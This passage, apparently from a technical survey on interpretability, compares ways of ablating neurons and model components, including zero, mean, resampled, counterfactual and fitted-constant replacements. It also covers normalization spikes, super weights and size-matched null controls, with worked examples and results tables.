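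Resample ablation, which replaces the neuron's value with its value on a random input, avoids that last problem. But an ordinary value can still conflict with the rest of the current prompt, and the result depends on which input is drawn, so researchers have to average over many draws.

A matched counterfactual reduces the conflict. For "The capital of Ireland is", the altered prompt could be "The capital of France is", which shares every word but one. Someone has to design such pairs for each task, and some tasks have no good ones. The replacement also still depends on the prompt. Li and Janson therefore call this a partial ablation, as opposed to a total ablation, in which the replacement is independent of the prompt. (Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, to restore an answer that the model has lost.)

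Adding noise to the activation is another partial ablation, because the original value is still part of the sum. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead performs a total ablation, replacing the original value with a random draw from a normal distribution that has the component's usual mean and standard deviation.

Li and Janson introduced the use of a fitted constant, a method they call optimal ablation. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's. For one neuron at one position, the constant is a single number, so a researcher could try a range of values instead.

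### Deletion and spoofing

The argument for the fitted constant depends on distinguishing two effects of ablation. Ablation removes the information the component carried about the prompt, which is called deletion, and it can also do harm when the replacement value passes false information to later layers, which is called spoofing.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier responded sensibly to missing that information, it would give each label a probability of 50%, and its loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead gives the component its value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label, and its loss is infinite. The component's original information is gone in both cases, so spoofing accounts for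 the entire difference.

Li and Janson argue that avoiding off-distribution states, meaning internal states unlike any that the model produces on ordinary inputs, is both too strict and too lenient a standard for preventing spoofing. It is too strict because the other neurons in a layer nearly always determine what a given neuron's activation should be. Almost any replacement therefore creates a combination that the model would never produce, but later layers may respond to it exactly as before. The standard is also too lenient, since the classifier in the example can fail completely while the component takes an ordinary value.

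### Why the best constant does the least harm

Let $h(a)$ be the average harm over the reference set when the neuron always has the value $a$:

$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x,a), \mathcal{M}(x))$$

The fitted constant $a^*$ is the value that makes $h$ smallest. Now take any other replacement $A$, which may be random but must be independent of the prompt. Because of this independence, its average harm is just the average of $h$ over the values that $A$ can take:

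$$\mathbb{E}_A[h(A)] \ge h(a^*)$$

The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the minimum. The proof covers resampling as well as the simplest cases, zero and the mean, where $A$ has only one value. It does not apply to matched counterfactuals or added noise, because these depend on the prompt.

The proof covers only replacements that carry no information about the current prompt, so they all delete the same information. If zeroing does more harm than $a^*$, deletion can't explain the difference, so Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing. The harm that remains under $a^*$ comes from deletion and any spoofing that no constant can avoid.

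The proof has limits that matter for work on single facts. It concerns the average harm over a set of prompts, so zero may do less harm than $a^*$ on a given prompt. It also applies only to the measure of harm used to fit $a^*$. If the reference set contains a single prompt, the best constant is the neuron's own activation on that prompt, so the measured harm is zero. Researchers should fit $a^*$ on many varied prompts and measure the harm on different ones.

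Li and Janson compared the replacements on sentences in which one named person gives something to another. GPT-2 Small has to supply the recipient's name, such as "John" if Mary is handing over an apple. They ablated 156 components one at a time and measured the harm by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the matched counterfactual, they replaced the names with other names.

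| Replacement | Average harm | Fitted constant's harm as a share of this, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Random input | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Fitted constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

If this argument is right, spoofing caused at least 89% of the harm from zeroing the median component, 82% from resampling it and 67% from replacing it with its mean. For the median component, the matched counterfactual did about as much harm as the fitted constant, but its average harm across components was more than eight times as high, so it must have been much more harmful for some components.

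These components were 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, not single neurons. A head or an MLP layer outputs a whole vector, and Li and Janson fitted a separate vector for each token position. With so many more values to adjust than a neuron's single number, a harmless replacement is much easier to find. Spoofing may therefore account for a smaller share of the harm when the component is one neuron, but these figures don't show whether it does.

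### The same drop from two different neurons

A worked example shows how much can depend on the replacement even for one neuron. Suppose that only "Dublin" and "Cork" have a realistic chance of completing "The capital of Ireland is", and that the score of "Dublin", also called its logit, is 2 higher than that of "Cork". The probability of "Dublin" is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} = 0.88$$

Suppose also that one neuron has an activation of 5 on this prompt and that each unit of activation adds 1 to Dublin's lead.

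This could be a constant neuron, with an activation of 5 on every prompt. It carries no information about the input, and the rest of the model has adapted to its constant output during training. Or it could be an Ireland neuron, with an activation of 5 on prompts about Ireland and 0 on all others. The reference set has one question about the capital of each of 20 countries, including Ireland. To find the fitted constant, suppose that on each of the other 19 questions, the right answer leads "Dublin" by 6 when the Ireland neuron is at 0.

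| Replacement | Probability of "Dublin", constant neuron | Probability of "Dublin", Ireland neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Zero | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean over Ireland prompts | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mean over 20 countries | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Random country, averaged over draws | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Value from the France prompt | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Fitted constant, 20 countries | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Zeroing either neuron turns a lead of 2 into a deficit of 3, so zeroing can't distinguish them. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean over Ireland prompts can't either, because both means are 5 and the ablation changes nothing. The mean over 20 countries does distinguish them, because it is 5 for the constant neuron and 0.25 for the Ireland neuron.

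Both kinds of neuron may exist in real models. The knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT were close to zero on random prompts. Zero is therefore close to their mean over unrelated text, and the objection that zeroing removes a constant push barely applies to them. The neurons they chose by activation look more like the constant neuron, since they were about equally active on every kind of text. Yet zeroing those barely changed the probability of the right answer, so the answer doesn't necessarily depend on a neuron's steady contribution.

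### Choosing the reference set

Mean ablation removes only the information that varies within the reference set. If every prompt in the set is about Ireland, the mean still includes any part of the neuron's activation that is due to that topic.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turned this into a formula. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that carried much of the verdict. They paired each true statement $x$ with a false one, $x'$, that differed in a single detail. They then placed every replacement value on a scale they call the dose:

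$$\lambda(a) = \frac{2a - n(x) - n(x')}{n(x) - n(x')}$$

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own activation, −1 if it takes its activation on the other statement, and 0 if its activation is set halfway between the two, where it no longer favors either verdict. If a fraction $q$ of the reference set belongs to the same class as the current statement, mean ablation gives an average dose of $2q - 1$. If the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements, the average dose is 0. If it contains only true statements, the average dose on a true statement is 1, so mean ablation leaves the neuron's activation unchanged on average.

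Individual statements can receive large doses even when the average dose is 0. Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in size under mean ablation. These occur when the neuron's activation barely differs between the true and the false statement, because even a modest shift is then large by comparison. Resampling from a balanced set is equally likely to give a dose near 1, if the sampled statement is of the same class, or near −1, if it is not.

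The formula also shows that setting a neuron's activation to zero need not switch it off. If the Ireland neuron has an activation of 5 on the Ireland prompt and 0 on the France prompt, zeroing it gives a dose of −1, the same as copying its value from the France prompt. Multiplying its activation by −3, as Yona and colleagues did with their Obama neuron, would give a dose of −7. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses of later components stopped being linear beyond −1, so a dose that extreme is a poor guide to what a neuron does at its normal activations.

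For the Dublin question, a researcher could use at least two reference sets. One contains questions about the capitals of many countries. The neuron's mean activation on this set preserves its response to "capital" but removes its response to the particular country. The other set contains many kinds of questions about Ireland, such as its population or currency, and the mean preserves the response to Ireland but removes the response to "capital". If a neuron responds to every mention of Ireland, replacing its activation will harm the model's answer only when the mean comes from the first set. If it responds to every question about a capital, the replacement will harm the answer only when the mean comes from the second. If it responds to the combination, either mean should harm the answer.

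The choice of token positions also matters. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position, but very few prompts reach the last positions. If only one prompt is that long, the mean at its last position is its own value, so the replacement keeps the information it was supposed to remove. They therefore pooled all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When zeroing a component, they left the first position alone, because it holds a padding token that is the same in every prompt and attention heads often attend to it by default. A researcher studying facts could make a similar mistake by ablating a neuron at the last word but averaging over every word in the sentence. A neuron that is always 5 on last words and 0 elsewhere would then seem to carry information about the answer.

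### Objections to counterfactuals and fitted constants

A counterfactual value removes information and also pushes the model towards the other answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues gave a single MLP neuron its activation from the opposite statement, and the model's preference for the correct verdict fell by 53%. The swap moved the dose from 1 to −1, twice as far as a neutral value of 0 would have. If the preference changes linearly with the dose, a neutral value would have reduced it by only about 26%, and the rest of the fall came from pushing the model towards the wrong verdict.

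This objection is serious if researchers want to know how much the answer depends on the neuron. It matters much less if they want to know whether the neuron helps the model tell Ireland from France, because a push towards "Paris" is then part of the evidence.

The fitted constant has the opposite weakness, since it may itself push the model toward the right answer. In the worked example it comes out at about 2.5, ten times the mean. This raises the probability of "Dublin" on the Ireland prompt to 0.38, instead of 0.06, because the neuron now gives "Dublin" a moderate push on every prompt. On each of the other 19 prompts, the probability of "Dublin" rises from 0.2% to 2.9%. The fitting procedure still selects this value because the average harm over the 20 prompts is less than half of what it is under mean ablation. But the drop on the Ireland prompt is smaller partly because the replacement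 favors the right answer there.

Li and Janson also acknowledge that a fitted constant may activate a mechanism that the model did not use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. That argument seems weaker for a simple fact, which a model may well be able to recall in several ways. They add that if a component usually carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that hedges between the possible inputs. So the harm measured with a fitted constant can overestimate or underestimate the effect of deletion.

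### How much the choice changes results

In some experiments, the choice of replacement value barely matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for school mathematics problems. Zeroing the heads reduced performance on those problems by 41%, and mean ablation reduced it by 36%, with an uncertainty of about 6 points on each figure. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns with zero, mean and counterfactual values. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) also found similar patterns when they replaced weights with zeros or means in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*.

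One likely reason for such agreement is that the average activation is often already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much accuracy on grammar tests fell under zero and mean ablation. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 in five model families, including Llama and Mistral, where average activations were within about 0.0001 of zero. It was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages were well away from zero. It is therefore worth checking the averages before assuming that the choice doesn't matter, particularly because so much ablation research uses GPT-2. The check should cover the chosen neurons themselves, because Ahmad and colleagues found that task-specialized neurons rarely rest at zero, even in newer models.

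The choice of replacement can change both how large a component's effect appears and how components rank. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested 24 groups of components in GPT-2 Small on factual recall. The first MLP layer ranked first whether the researchers used zeros, means or values from another input, but the size of its effect varied. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tried to identify GPT-2 Small's backup heads, which help when other heads fail, by ablating each head alone. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the resulting ranking scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means.

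The choice of replacement matters most when a researcher replaces nearly everything. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) identified the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to individual predictions in a model built like GPT-2 Small. He first removed those components to see whether the prediction changed, then kept only them and replaced all the others.

| Replacement | Prediction changed when he removed the components | Prediction survived when he kept only the components |
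|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Random input | 75% | 3% |

Depending on the replacement, the results of removing the chosen components differ by at most seven percentage points, while the results of keeping only those components differ by thirty, with zero giving by far the most favorable result. Oskin explains that much of what a model adds to the residual stream pushes against the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing the other components removes this effect, making it easier for the few that remain to produce that token. A claim that a handful of neurons is enough to produce a fact is therefore much weaker if it rests on zeroing the rest of the model.

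### Is zero steadier than the mean?

Some researchers choose zero because it gives more repeatable results. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained six language models into reward models, which score a chatbot's possible responses and help to train it. They trained each model for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, using three random seeds. They then ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data and measured how often the model still gave the highest score to the response that people had preferred.

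Tanwar and Atanasova found that results varied more between seeds under mean ablation than under zero ablation in 17 of 18 comparisons. By their measure, the median spread was 14.5 for mean ablation and 1.6 for zero ablation. In one small model trained for helpfulness, the figures were 42.7 and 1.75. They therefore used zero ablation in all their other experiments.

Zeroing the neurons gives clearly steadier results, but that doesn't show it is the better measure of what they do. A model that guessed between two responses would score 50%, and in half of the 18 cases the zeroed model scored within 3 points of that. A model that has stopped working will reliably score about 50%, so some of the steadiness may reflect how much damage zeroing does. This is more likely because the selection method favored neurons with high average activations, for which zero is furthest from normal.

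With mean ablation, average accuracy ranged from 7% to 79%, and the top figure is higher than any of the intact models scored in validation. Losing information should move a model towards 50%, not far below it, so mean ablation was not simply removing information. It may have reversed some of the models' preferences, or it may have made the scores of the two responses equal, with ties counted as errors.

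Other studies found that zeros gave less consistent results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of attention heads and low-resource languages, kept only selected heads working and found that the remaining accuracy varied more when the other heads were replaced with zeros than with means. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that results varied by 24% with zeros and 5% with noise. Neither zeros nor means are more consistent in general, so researchers should repeat the comparison on their own model and neurons.

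### Which replacement suits which question

Zero is the right choice for testing what would happen if someone deleted the neuron from the model, because setting its activation to zero has exactly the same effect as setting its output weights to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero in this way, as a deliberately aggressive test, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the component.

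The mean is better for testing whether the model uses the neuron's information about the current prompt, provided that the reference set varies in the relevant respect. Resampling tests much the same thing with values that the neuron really takes, but it requires more runs. A fitted constant is best for estimating how much of the harm comes from lost information, although the researcher should check whether the constant pushes the model toward one of the answers. A matched counterfactual suits a narrower question, such as whether the neuron helps the model distinguish Ireland from France. Added noise is useful for measuring how the harm grows with the size of the disturbance, but it is a poor way to remove a precise piece of information.

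To test the claim that a neuron supplies "Dublin", it is sensible to first replace the neuron's activation with its mean over capital questions about many countries, and then with a constant fitted to the same kind of questions. If the model still answers "Dublin" after both replacements and fails only when the activation is set to zero, the neuron probably makes a steady contribution that the model relies on whatever the country.

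## Testing whether any disturbance would do the same harm

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, an ablation shifts the residual stream, and in some places a small shift can badly disrupt a model's output. Qin and colleagues found an extreme example in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the model that stopped naming Paris as the capital of France when they zeroed three units. With only the first unit zeroed, the probability of "Paris" was 73.8%. With two zeroed, it was 45.7%, and "Paris" was still the top answer. With all three zeroed, it was 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 tokens ranked higher.

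The loss of "Paris" is no evidence that the three units stored it, because with all three at zero the model also answered "Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?" and "What is 2 + 2?" with strings of backslashes. Zeroing the second unit cut the probability of the right answer by 38% in relative terms, compared with 29% for the knowledge neurons in BERT, so a test that stopped at two units and asked no other question would have looked like a knowledge-neuron result.

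### How few units it takes

To find the units, Qin and colleagues took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its input vectors 100 times, and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the top unit, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. They did this in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In six models, zeroing just three units was enough, while the most resistant, Qwen2.5-32B, required 45. In the DeepSeek model, they found the same three units using 16 other passages in five languages.

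The damage varied enormously between models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7 to 101 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. (The paper's abstract attributes the larger rise to a 72-billion-parameter model, but the results give that model's perplexity as about 22,000.) A model that guessed evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 256,000, so the damaged model did far worse than guessing. Lost information alone can't explain that, so the later layers must have been making confident predictions that were wrong.

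The collapse was also sudden. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical units and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Zeroing any one of these units raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 25. Zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million, so ablating one unit at a time would not have revealed the collapse.

The critical units seem to be coordinates of the MLP layer's output and are probably not MLP neurons, though the paper defines them too loosely to be certain. Each coordinate sums contributions from every neuron in the layer. Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion "neurons" in a 72-billion-parameter model, while Qwen2.5-72B has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons. They also place most of the critical units in "down_proj", which corresponds to the matrix $W_{out}$.

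One of their comparisons does seem to involve actual neurons. In newer models, two input matrices each produce a number for every neuron, and the neuron's activation comes from multiplying the two numbers, so zeroing either one silences the neuron. Zeroing ten such numbers at random in Llama-3.2-1B left perplexity at 17.9, while zeroing the ten highest-ranked raised it to 74. So silencing a few MLP neurons can do broad damage, though far short of a collapse.

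Qin and colleagues also zeroed up to 1,000 random units, and up to 1,000 chosen by activation or gradient, with modest effects. This shows that the critical units are unusual. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a different disturbance at the same place. The nearest they came to testing that was to multiply the critical units by various factors instead of zeroing them. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, which has seven such units:

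| Units multiplied by | Distance moved, relative to the original values | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 1 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 2 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,296 |
| −5 | 6 | 189 |

Reversing the units' signs did far less harm than zeroing them, even though it moves them twice as far, so the harm doesn't depend only on the size of the disturbance. The model seems to rely on these units having large values, and much less on whether those values are positive or negative.

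### Why models have such places

In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that a few outlier weights cause spikes at particular coordinates of a model's output vectors, and that disabling those weights badly degrades the model (recounted in Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). Later work separated two kinds of outlier: coordinates of the residual stream that are large at most token positions, and coordinates that reach far more extreme values but only at one or two positions.

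The second kind better explains a collapse. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four of these values among about 40,000 numbers in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B as it processed a short text. The largest was around 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In some other models, including Mistral-7B, they also occurred at words such as "of", which appears in "The capital of Ireland is".

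When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity became too large to compute, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the activations to their average values instead barely changed perplexity or accuracy. The massive activations therefore carry almost no information that varies with the text. They resemble the constant neuron of the previous section, except that the whole model depends on their constant values.

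Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations, which did no harm. But changing an activation from 0.2 to zero is a disturbance about 10,000 times smaller than changing one from 2,000 to zero, so this control matches only the number of activations changed. Replacing activations with their averages provides much better evidence.

Normalization explains how a single number can matter so much. Llama models and many others rescale the residual stream before every attention and MLP layer, as well as at the end. If the stream at one position has $d$ coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$, the next layer receives

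$$y_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

where $g_j$ is a learned weight. Suppose that one of 4,096 coordinates is 2,000 and all the others are 0.2. The square root is then about 31, and each ordinary coordinate shrinks to 0.0064 before the learned weight applies. If an ablation sets the large coordinate to zero, the square root falls to 0.2 and each ordinary coordinate becomes 1. Everything else at that position has grown by a factor of about 156.

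The damage spreads to the rest of the text through attention. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations appear, later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that hold them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that normalization turns such a token into nearly the same vector on every prompt, which gives attention heads a fixed target. A head with nothing useful to copy can attend to that token, much as the GPT-2 head described earlier attends to the start of the text. If the massive activation disappears, the head's attention has to shift to other tokens.

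This also explains the strange results of multiplying the units by different factors. The formula squares each coordinate, so reversing a spike's sign doesn't change how the other coordinates are rescaled, but zeroing the spike does. Qin and colleagues reject normalization as an explanation. They report that zeroing the units changed "RMSNorm values" by exactly zero in every layer, and that removing normalization from one layer at a time did not prevent the collapse. Neither result is convincing. Zeroing a large coordinate has to change the square root, so the reported zero suggests that they compared the learned weights $g_j$, which ablation never alters. Removing normalization is itself a severe disturbance, and they don't report what it does to the undamaged model.

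The spikes begin in MLP neurons. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them to the intermediate activations of an MLP layer, and Yu and colleagues traced them further, to single entries in the output matrix that they call super weights. The super weight in Llama-7B is entry 3,968 of the output vector of neuron 7,003 in layer 2. Setting it to zero reduced average accuracy from 70% to 35% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the spike, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

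In their example, the intact model continues "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Zeroing neuron 7,003 throughout the text also removes the super weight's effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude from this prompt that the neuron stores knowledge about winter. Ablating the neuron only at the last token should be much safer, since the spike is usually elsewhere. But deleting a neuron's weights, as Yu and Ananiadou did in their comparison of scores, changes the neuron at every position.

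A weight's large size is not a reliable sign that zeroing it will wreck the model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and this wrecked all five models tested. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights and found no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. The evidence doesn't establish this, because those five models may have super weights that are not their largest weights. Yu and colleagues had found theirs by looking for spikes in activations.

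Some models have no spikes. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found no prominent massive activations in Qwen3-Next or GPT-OSS, whose designs give attention heads other ways to do nothing. Both models still have coordinates that are large at nearly every position, and Qiu and colleagues argue that these also serve mainly to rescale the rest of the stream. When they trained a standard 2-billion-parameter model with all values in the stream capped at 100, training failed, while a cap of 1,000 made the model only slightly worse. A researcher can check for both kinds of outlier in an afternoon by recording the largest coordinates at each layer and position.

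### Building a size-matched null

Most neurons don't produce a spike, and ablating them does subtler harm. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested whether such harm depends on what a component computed. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, they compared each ablation with an unrelated disturbance of the same size at the same place.

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba, a mechanism that processes the pieces of an image in sequence. Kousar and Zia ablated one attention or Mamba component at a time, which they call a block, by replacing its output with an average over 256 images. If $x$ is the block's output and $\bar{x}$ is the average, the ablation adds a disturbance to the residual stream:

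$$\Delta = \bar{x} - x$$

Kousar and Zia then left the block intact and added a scrambled version of $\Delta$. The shuffled null puts the coordinates of $\Delta$ in a random order, the same for all images. It has the same length as $\Delta$ and enters at the same place, but it no longer points in the direction that the block's output determined. The sign-flip null reverses the signs of about half the coordinates, chosen at random, and keeps every coordinate in place so that large values don't move into coordinates that are normally small. They used ten shuffles for each block and checked the result in the smallest model with three sets of sign flips.

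The content effect of a block is the harm from the real ablation minus the average harm from its nulls:

$$C = d - \bar{d}_{\text{null}}$$

Here $d$ is the fall in accuracy in percentage points. If $C$ is positive, the ablation did more harm than its size and location can explain. If $C$ is negative, the scrambled disturbance did more harm than the ablation.

A block that costs only 0.1 points can't have a large positive content effect, so Kousar and Zia also calculate a content share, $R$, for each model:

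$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[\,C_i^2 - v_i\,\right]_+}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

The sums run over the blocks, and subtracting $v_i$ corrects for sampling noise in $C_i^2$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. $R$ is 0 if the nulls reproduce the harm from every block, and 1 if the content effects are about as large as the harm.

A test could find no significant difference between an ablation and its nulls because there were too few data, so Kousar and Zia tested for equivalence. After a pilot but before the main runs, they decided to treat a difference of up to 0.10 points as negligible. They averaged $C$ over all the blocks in a model and required the average's 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.10 and +0.10.

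### What the nulls revealed

The test covered all 50,000 images in a standard validation set, for three sizes of MambaVision and two attention-only classifiers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small.

| Model | Average harm per block (points) | Highest content effect | Lowest content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | +0.25 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
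| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +1.01 | −1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | +4.22 | −8.75 | 0.91 |

For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the average content effect ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well within the margin. On average, disturbances that contained nothing the blocks had computed did the same harm as removing the blocks. The test can detect content where it matters, as in the second layer of DeiT-Small, where the ablation caused a loss of 9.7 points and its null disturbances caused a loss of 5.4.

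Average content effects can mislead because positive and negative effects cancel. Swin-T's average was only +0.07 points, even though eight of its twelve blocks differed significantly from their nulls. The content share doesn't have this problem, and by that measure MambaVision-T and MambaVision-B look much like Swin-T. MambaVision stands out mainly because removing any one block does so little harm.

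The content share can also mislead because it squares the content effects, so a null that does more harm than the real ablation counts as evidence of content. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the nulls did 10.1 points of harm and the real ablation only 1.4. Leaving that layer out would reduce the model's content share from 0.91 to about 0.46.

Kousar and Zia also plotted harm against the length of each disturbance relative to the residual stream. For the attention blocks in MambaVision-T, the nulls lay almost exactly on a straight line, with 5.4 points of harm per unit of relative length. The Mamba blocks were less sensitive. A disturbance about 19% as long as the stream did 0.58 points of harm at one attention block and 0.08 points at one Mamba block. An ordinary ablation study would have ranked one block as the most important in the model because ablating it did the most harm, 1.13 points.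 That block also received the largest disturbance, and its nulls did slightly more harm than the ablation.

The result depends on how one measures harm. When Kousar and Zia used the log probability of the right answer, almost every block in MambaVision-T had a significant content effect, though none was larger than about 0.1, or roughly a 10% change in the probability. When they used the right answer's rank among the 1,000 possible classes, these effects nearly vanished, so the blocks were changing the model's confidence rather than how it ranked the classes. Studies of factual knowledge usually report the probability of the answer, so they should report its rank as well.

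Removing many blocks together gave very different results. Ablating all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T lowered performance by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of their separate effects. For the six Mamba blocks, the drop was 3.9 points, or 3.7 times the sum. Disturbances in several blocks can reinforce one another if they point the same way, so the fairest null applies the same shuffle to all the blocks in a stage, which preserves the angles between their disturbances. These nulls lowered performance by 7.8 points for the attention blocks and 1.8 for the Mamba blocks. So the model needed much of what the blocks computed, but it could do without any single block.

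### The same test on one neuron

For a single neuron the disturbance is just the replacement value $a$ minus the activation $n$, times the output vector $w$:

$$\delta = (a - n)\,w$$

Every replacement value moves the stream along the same line, so comparing zero, the mean and values from other prompts can never show whether the direction of $w$ matters. A null can. The procedure would be:

1. Ablate the neuron and record how far the probability of "Dublin" falls.
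2. Restore the neuron, shuffle the coordinates of $\delta$, add the result to the stream at the same layer and token position, and record the fall again.
3. Repeat with perhaps 100 different shuffles, then with random sign flips.
4. Subtract the average fall under the nulls from the fall under ablation.

The individual nulls matter as well as their average. If none of 100 shuffles does as much harm as the ablation, the harm depends on the neuron's particular direction, at roughly the 1% significance level. One shuffle is not enough. In MambaVision-B, three blocks seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but these fell to between 0 and 0.09 points with ten.

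Two invented neurons show how the test can come out. Both are in the last layer, so only normalization and the scoring of the vocabulary follow. The residual stream has a length of 50. "Dublin" has a score of 11.23, and each of 50,000 other tokens has a score of 0, which gives "Dublin" a probability of 60%. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a shuffled vector is usually almost at right angles to the stream. Adding one that is $r$ times as long as the stream makes the stream longer, and normalization then shrinks every score:

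$$s' = \frac{s}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

The first neuron has zero activation on the Dublin prompt, but its mean activation on the reference set is 8. Its output vector has length 2.5 and is also at right angles to the stream. Mean ablation therefore adds a vector of length 20, so $r$ is 0.4. The score of "Dublin" falls to 10.43, which reduces its probability to 40%. The output vector also lowers the score very slightly, so the final probability is 39%.

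The second neuron has an activation of 2 on this prompt and a mean of 0, and its output vector has a length of 1. The disturbance is 4% as long as the stream, so rescaling has little effect. But the neuron was adding 0.8 to the score of "Dublin", and without that contribution the word's probability falls to 40%.

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from ablation (points) | 21 | 20 |
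| Average harm from shuffled nulls | 20 | 0.2 |
| Content effect | 1 | 19.8 |

The two neurons look the same if we only ablate them. The first has nothing to do with Dublin, and almost any vector as long as its output would have done the same damage. The second matters because of the direction of its output.

In this example, harm rises steeply with the size of the disturbance. The shuffled nulls cause losses of about 1, 5, 20 and 49 points when $r$ is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. Plotting harm against size for both the ablation and its nulls shows whether the ablation does more harm than its size predicts.

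### When the null itself misleads

Kousar and Zia studied image classifiers and ablated whole blocks. They used one language model, but only to check a different technique. It is therefore uncertain how well their control works for single neurons in a language model, and there are reasons to expect errors in both directions.

Shuffled disturbances may be unnaturally harmless. If later layers read only some directions in the residual stream, a shuffled vector will mostly miss them, while the output vector of any working neuron will tend to hit them. Almost every neuron would then show a content effect. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that a direction to which the network is especially sensitive will count as content. A stricter null would borrow the output vector $w_j$ of another neuron in the same layer and stretch it to the right length:

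$$\delta_{\text{null}} = |a - n|\,\lVert w\rVert\,\frac{w_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

The model uses this direction. If ablating the Dublin neuron does much more harm than disturbing a hundred such directions, the result is far more persuasive.

Shuffling can also be too harsh, as it was in the first layer of DeiT-Small. Language models are prone to this because they have outlier coordinates. Qiu and colleagues found that the learned normalization weight of an outlier coordinate can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1. If the ablation's disturbance is concentrated in such a coordinate, shuffling could move it to an ordinary one, where its effect on the next layer would be more than 150 times as strong. Sign flips keep each magnitude in its original coordinate, so a large gap between the shuffled and sign-flipped nulls suggests that this has happened.

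Spikes are a harder case, because zeroing one shortens the residual stream, while adding a shuffled vector lengthens it. In the earlier example, zeroing the coordinate at 2,000 magnified all the ordinary coordinates by a factor of about 156. A shuffled null would leave that spike in place and add a second one elsewhere, which would shrink the ordinary coordinates by only about 30%. The null would probably do much less harm, so the spike would appear to have a large content effect even though it is nearly the same on every prompt. Replacing the spike with its mean does almost no harm, which shows that this reading is wrong. It therefore makes sense to try mean ablation first and build the nulls from the disturbance it causes.

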